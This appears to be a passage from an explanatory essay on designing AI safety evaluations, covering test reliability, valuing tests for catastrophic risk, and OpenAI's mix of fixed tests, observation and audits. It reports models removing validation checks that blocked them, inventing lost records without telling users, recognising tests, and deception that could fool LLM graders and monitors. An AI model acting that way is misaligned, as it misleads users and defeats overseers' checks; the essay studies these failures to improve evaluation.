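Evaluations with wider coverage are often less reliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford AI evaluation researcher Anka Reuel says that going from testing a model to a whole system, and then to several agents together, adds many sources of variation to the result. A realistic simulation of agents could include important failures that a narrow but very reliable question set could miss, but it might need hundreds of runs to measure them.

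Fresh questions protect against a model having trained on them, but they make it harder to compare models over time. If a new model does better on new questions, the questions may just have been easier. According to Ryan, Anthropic also recommends that outsiders be able to reproduce a result, which is harder when the questions are secret. A developer can compromise by keeping some questions fixed, replacing others for each release, and running the previous model on the new ones as well.

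The conflicts are worst for tests of rare catastrophic failures. If no released model has caused a catastrophe, such a test can't improve the prediction of past outcomes, so stepwise selection would drop it. If every current model passes, the test can't rank them, so a rule that requires room below the ceiling would drop it too. But the test is meant to catch the first model that fails.

Valuing tests one at a time can also fail. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cost $1 billion instead of $15 million, with the other numbers unchanged. The developer should then release the model only if the chance of danger is below about 0.1%. Even if misses are independent, the chance is still 1.2% after one clean result and 0.26% after two, so neither the first test nor the first two together could change the decision to hold the model. Three clean results lower it to 0.06%, which would justify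 a release, and the three tests together are worth about $290,000. A developer that bought each test only if it was worthwhile alone would miss this value because it would never buy the first test.

That value also depends on the misses being independent. If a third of dangerous models are hard to catch, as in the earlier example, three clean results leave a 0.52% chance of danger, and the developer should still hold the model. For a catastrophic risk, then, a set of similar tests may have no value however many it contains, so using a different method may matter much more than a small gain in reliability.

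It seems best to choose tests for common misbehaviour separately from tests for catastrophic risks. For common misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, a developer could choose tests by their cost and how much they measurably improve its predictions, where it has production rates to compare against. For catastrophic risks, it could keep at least one test for each way it thinks a disaster could happen, and prefer tests that use different methods. It should check that a model deliberately made dangerous fails each of these tests, because a test that every model passes may be broken.

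### OpenAI's three sources of evidence

OpenAI said in its December 2026 post on measuring alignment that it combines fixed tests, observation of training and real use, and audits in which AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. It claims that the three together provide stronger evidence than any one alone.

| Source | What it is good for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Comparing models on known failures | Models may recognise the test, and it covers only what its makers thought of |
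| Observation | Finding failures in real tasks | Users and tasks change, monitors miss things, and rare failures take a long time to appear |
| Audits | Finding failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for | Each audit adapts to the model, so results are hard to compare |

OpenAI itself describes the limits of fixed tests and observation. The limit of audits follows from how they work. The auditor can change the task and the environment, see what the model does, and adjust its next attempt. If an audit finds five failures in one model and three in another, the difference may come from the auditor's luck or computing power rather than from the models. The number of failures is therefore a poor input to a composite score.

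Audits can also improve the set by exposing gaps in the fixed tests. When an audit exposes a gap, OpenAI checks the finding and builds a new fixed test for it, which it can run on every model. Its audits have found models removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. A fixed test of either behaviour would show whether the next model does it less. But the fixed test would be easier to train towards than the audit, so the company needs to keep running both.

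The combination meets several of the criteria well. It uses different methods, and each can find failures that the others would probably miss. But the three aren't fully independent, because language models do much of the grading and monitoring, and a kind of deception that fools one grader may fool the rest. Simulated conversations can also look artificial to a model, as fixed tests do.

The post doesn't measure how much the combination adds. Its evidence that models with better scores on one test tended to do better in production supports the validity of that test, not the benefit of combining sources. OpenAI may well be right that the three are stronger together, and its examples show that audits can find failures worth testing for. To show how much each source adds, the company could record every serious failure it confirms, which source found it first, and whether the other two also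 detected it when they had the opportunity. It would also need to record the date of each discovery, because once an audit finding becomes a fixed test, the audit and the test will automatically agree on it.
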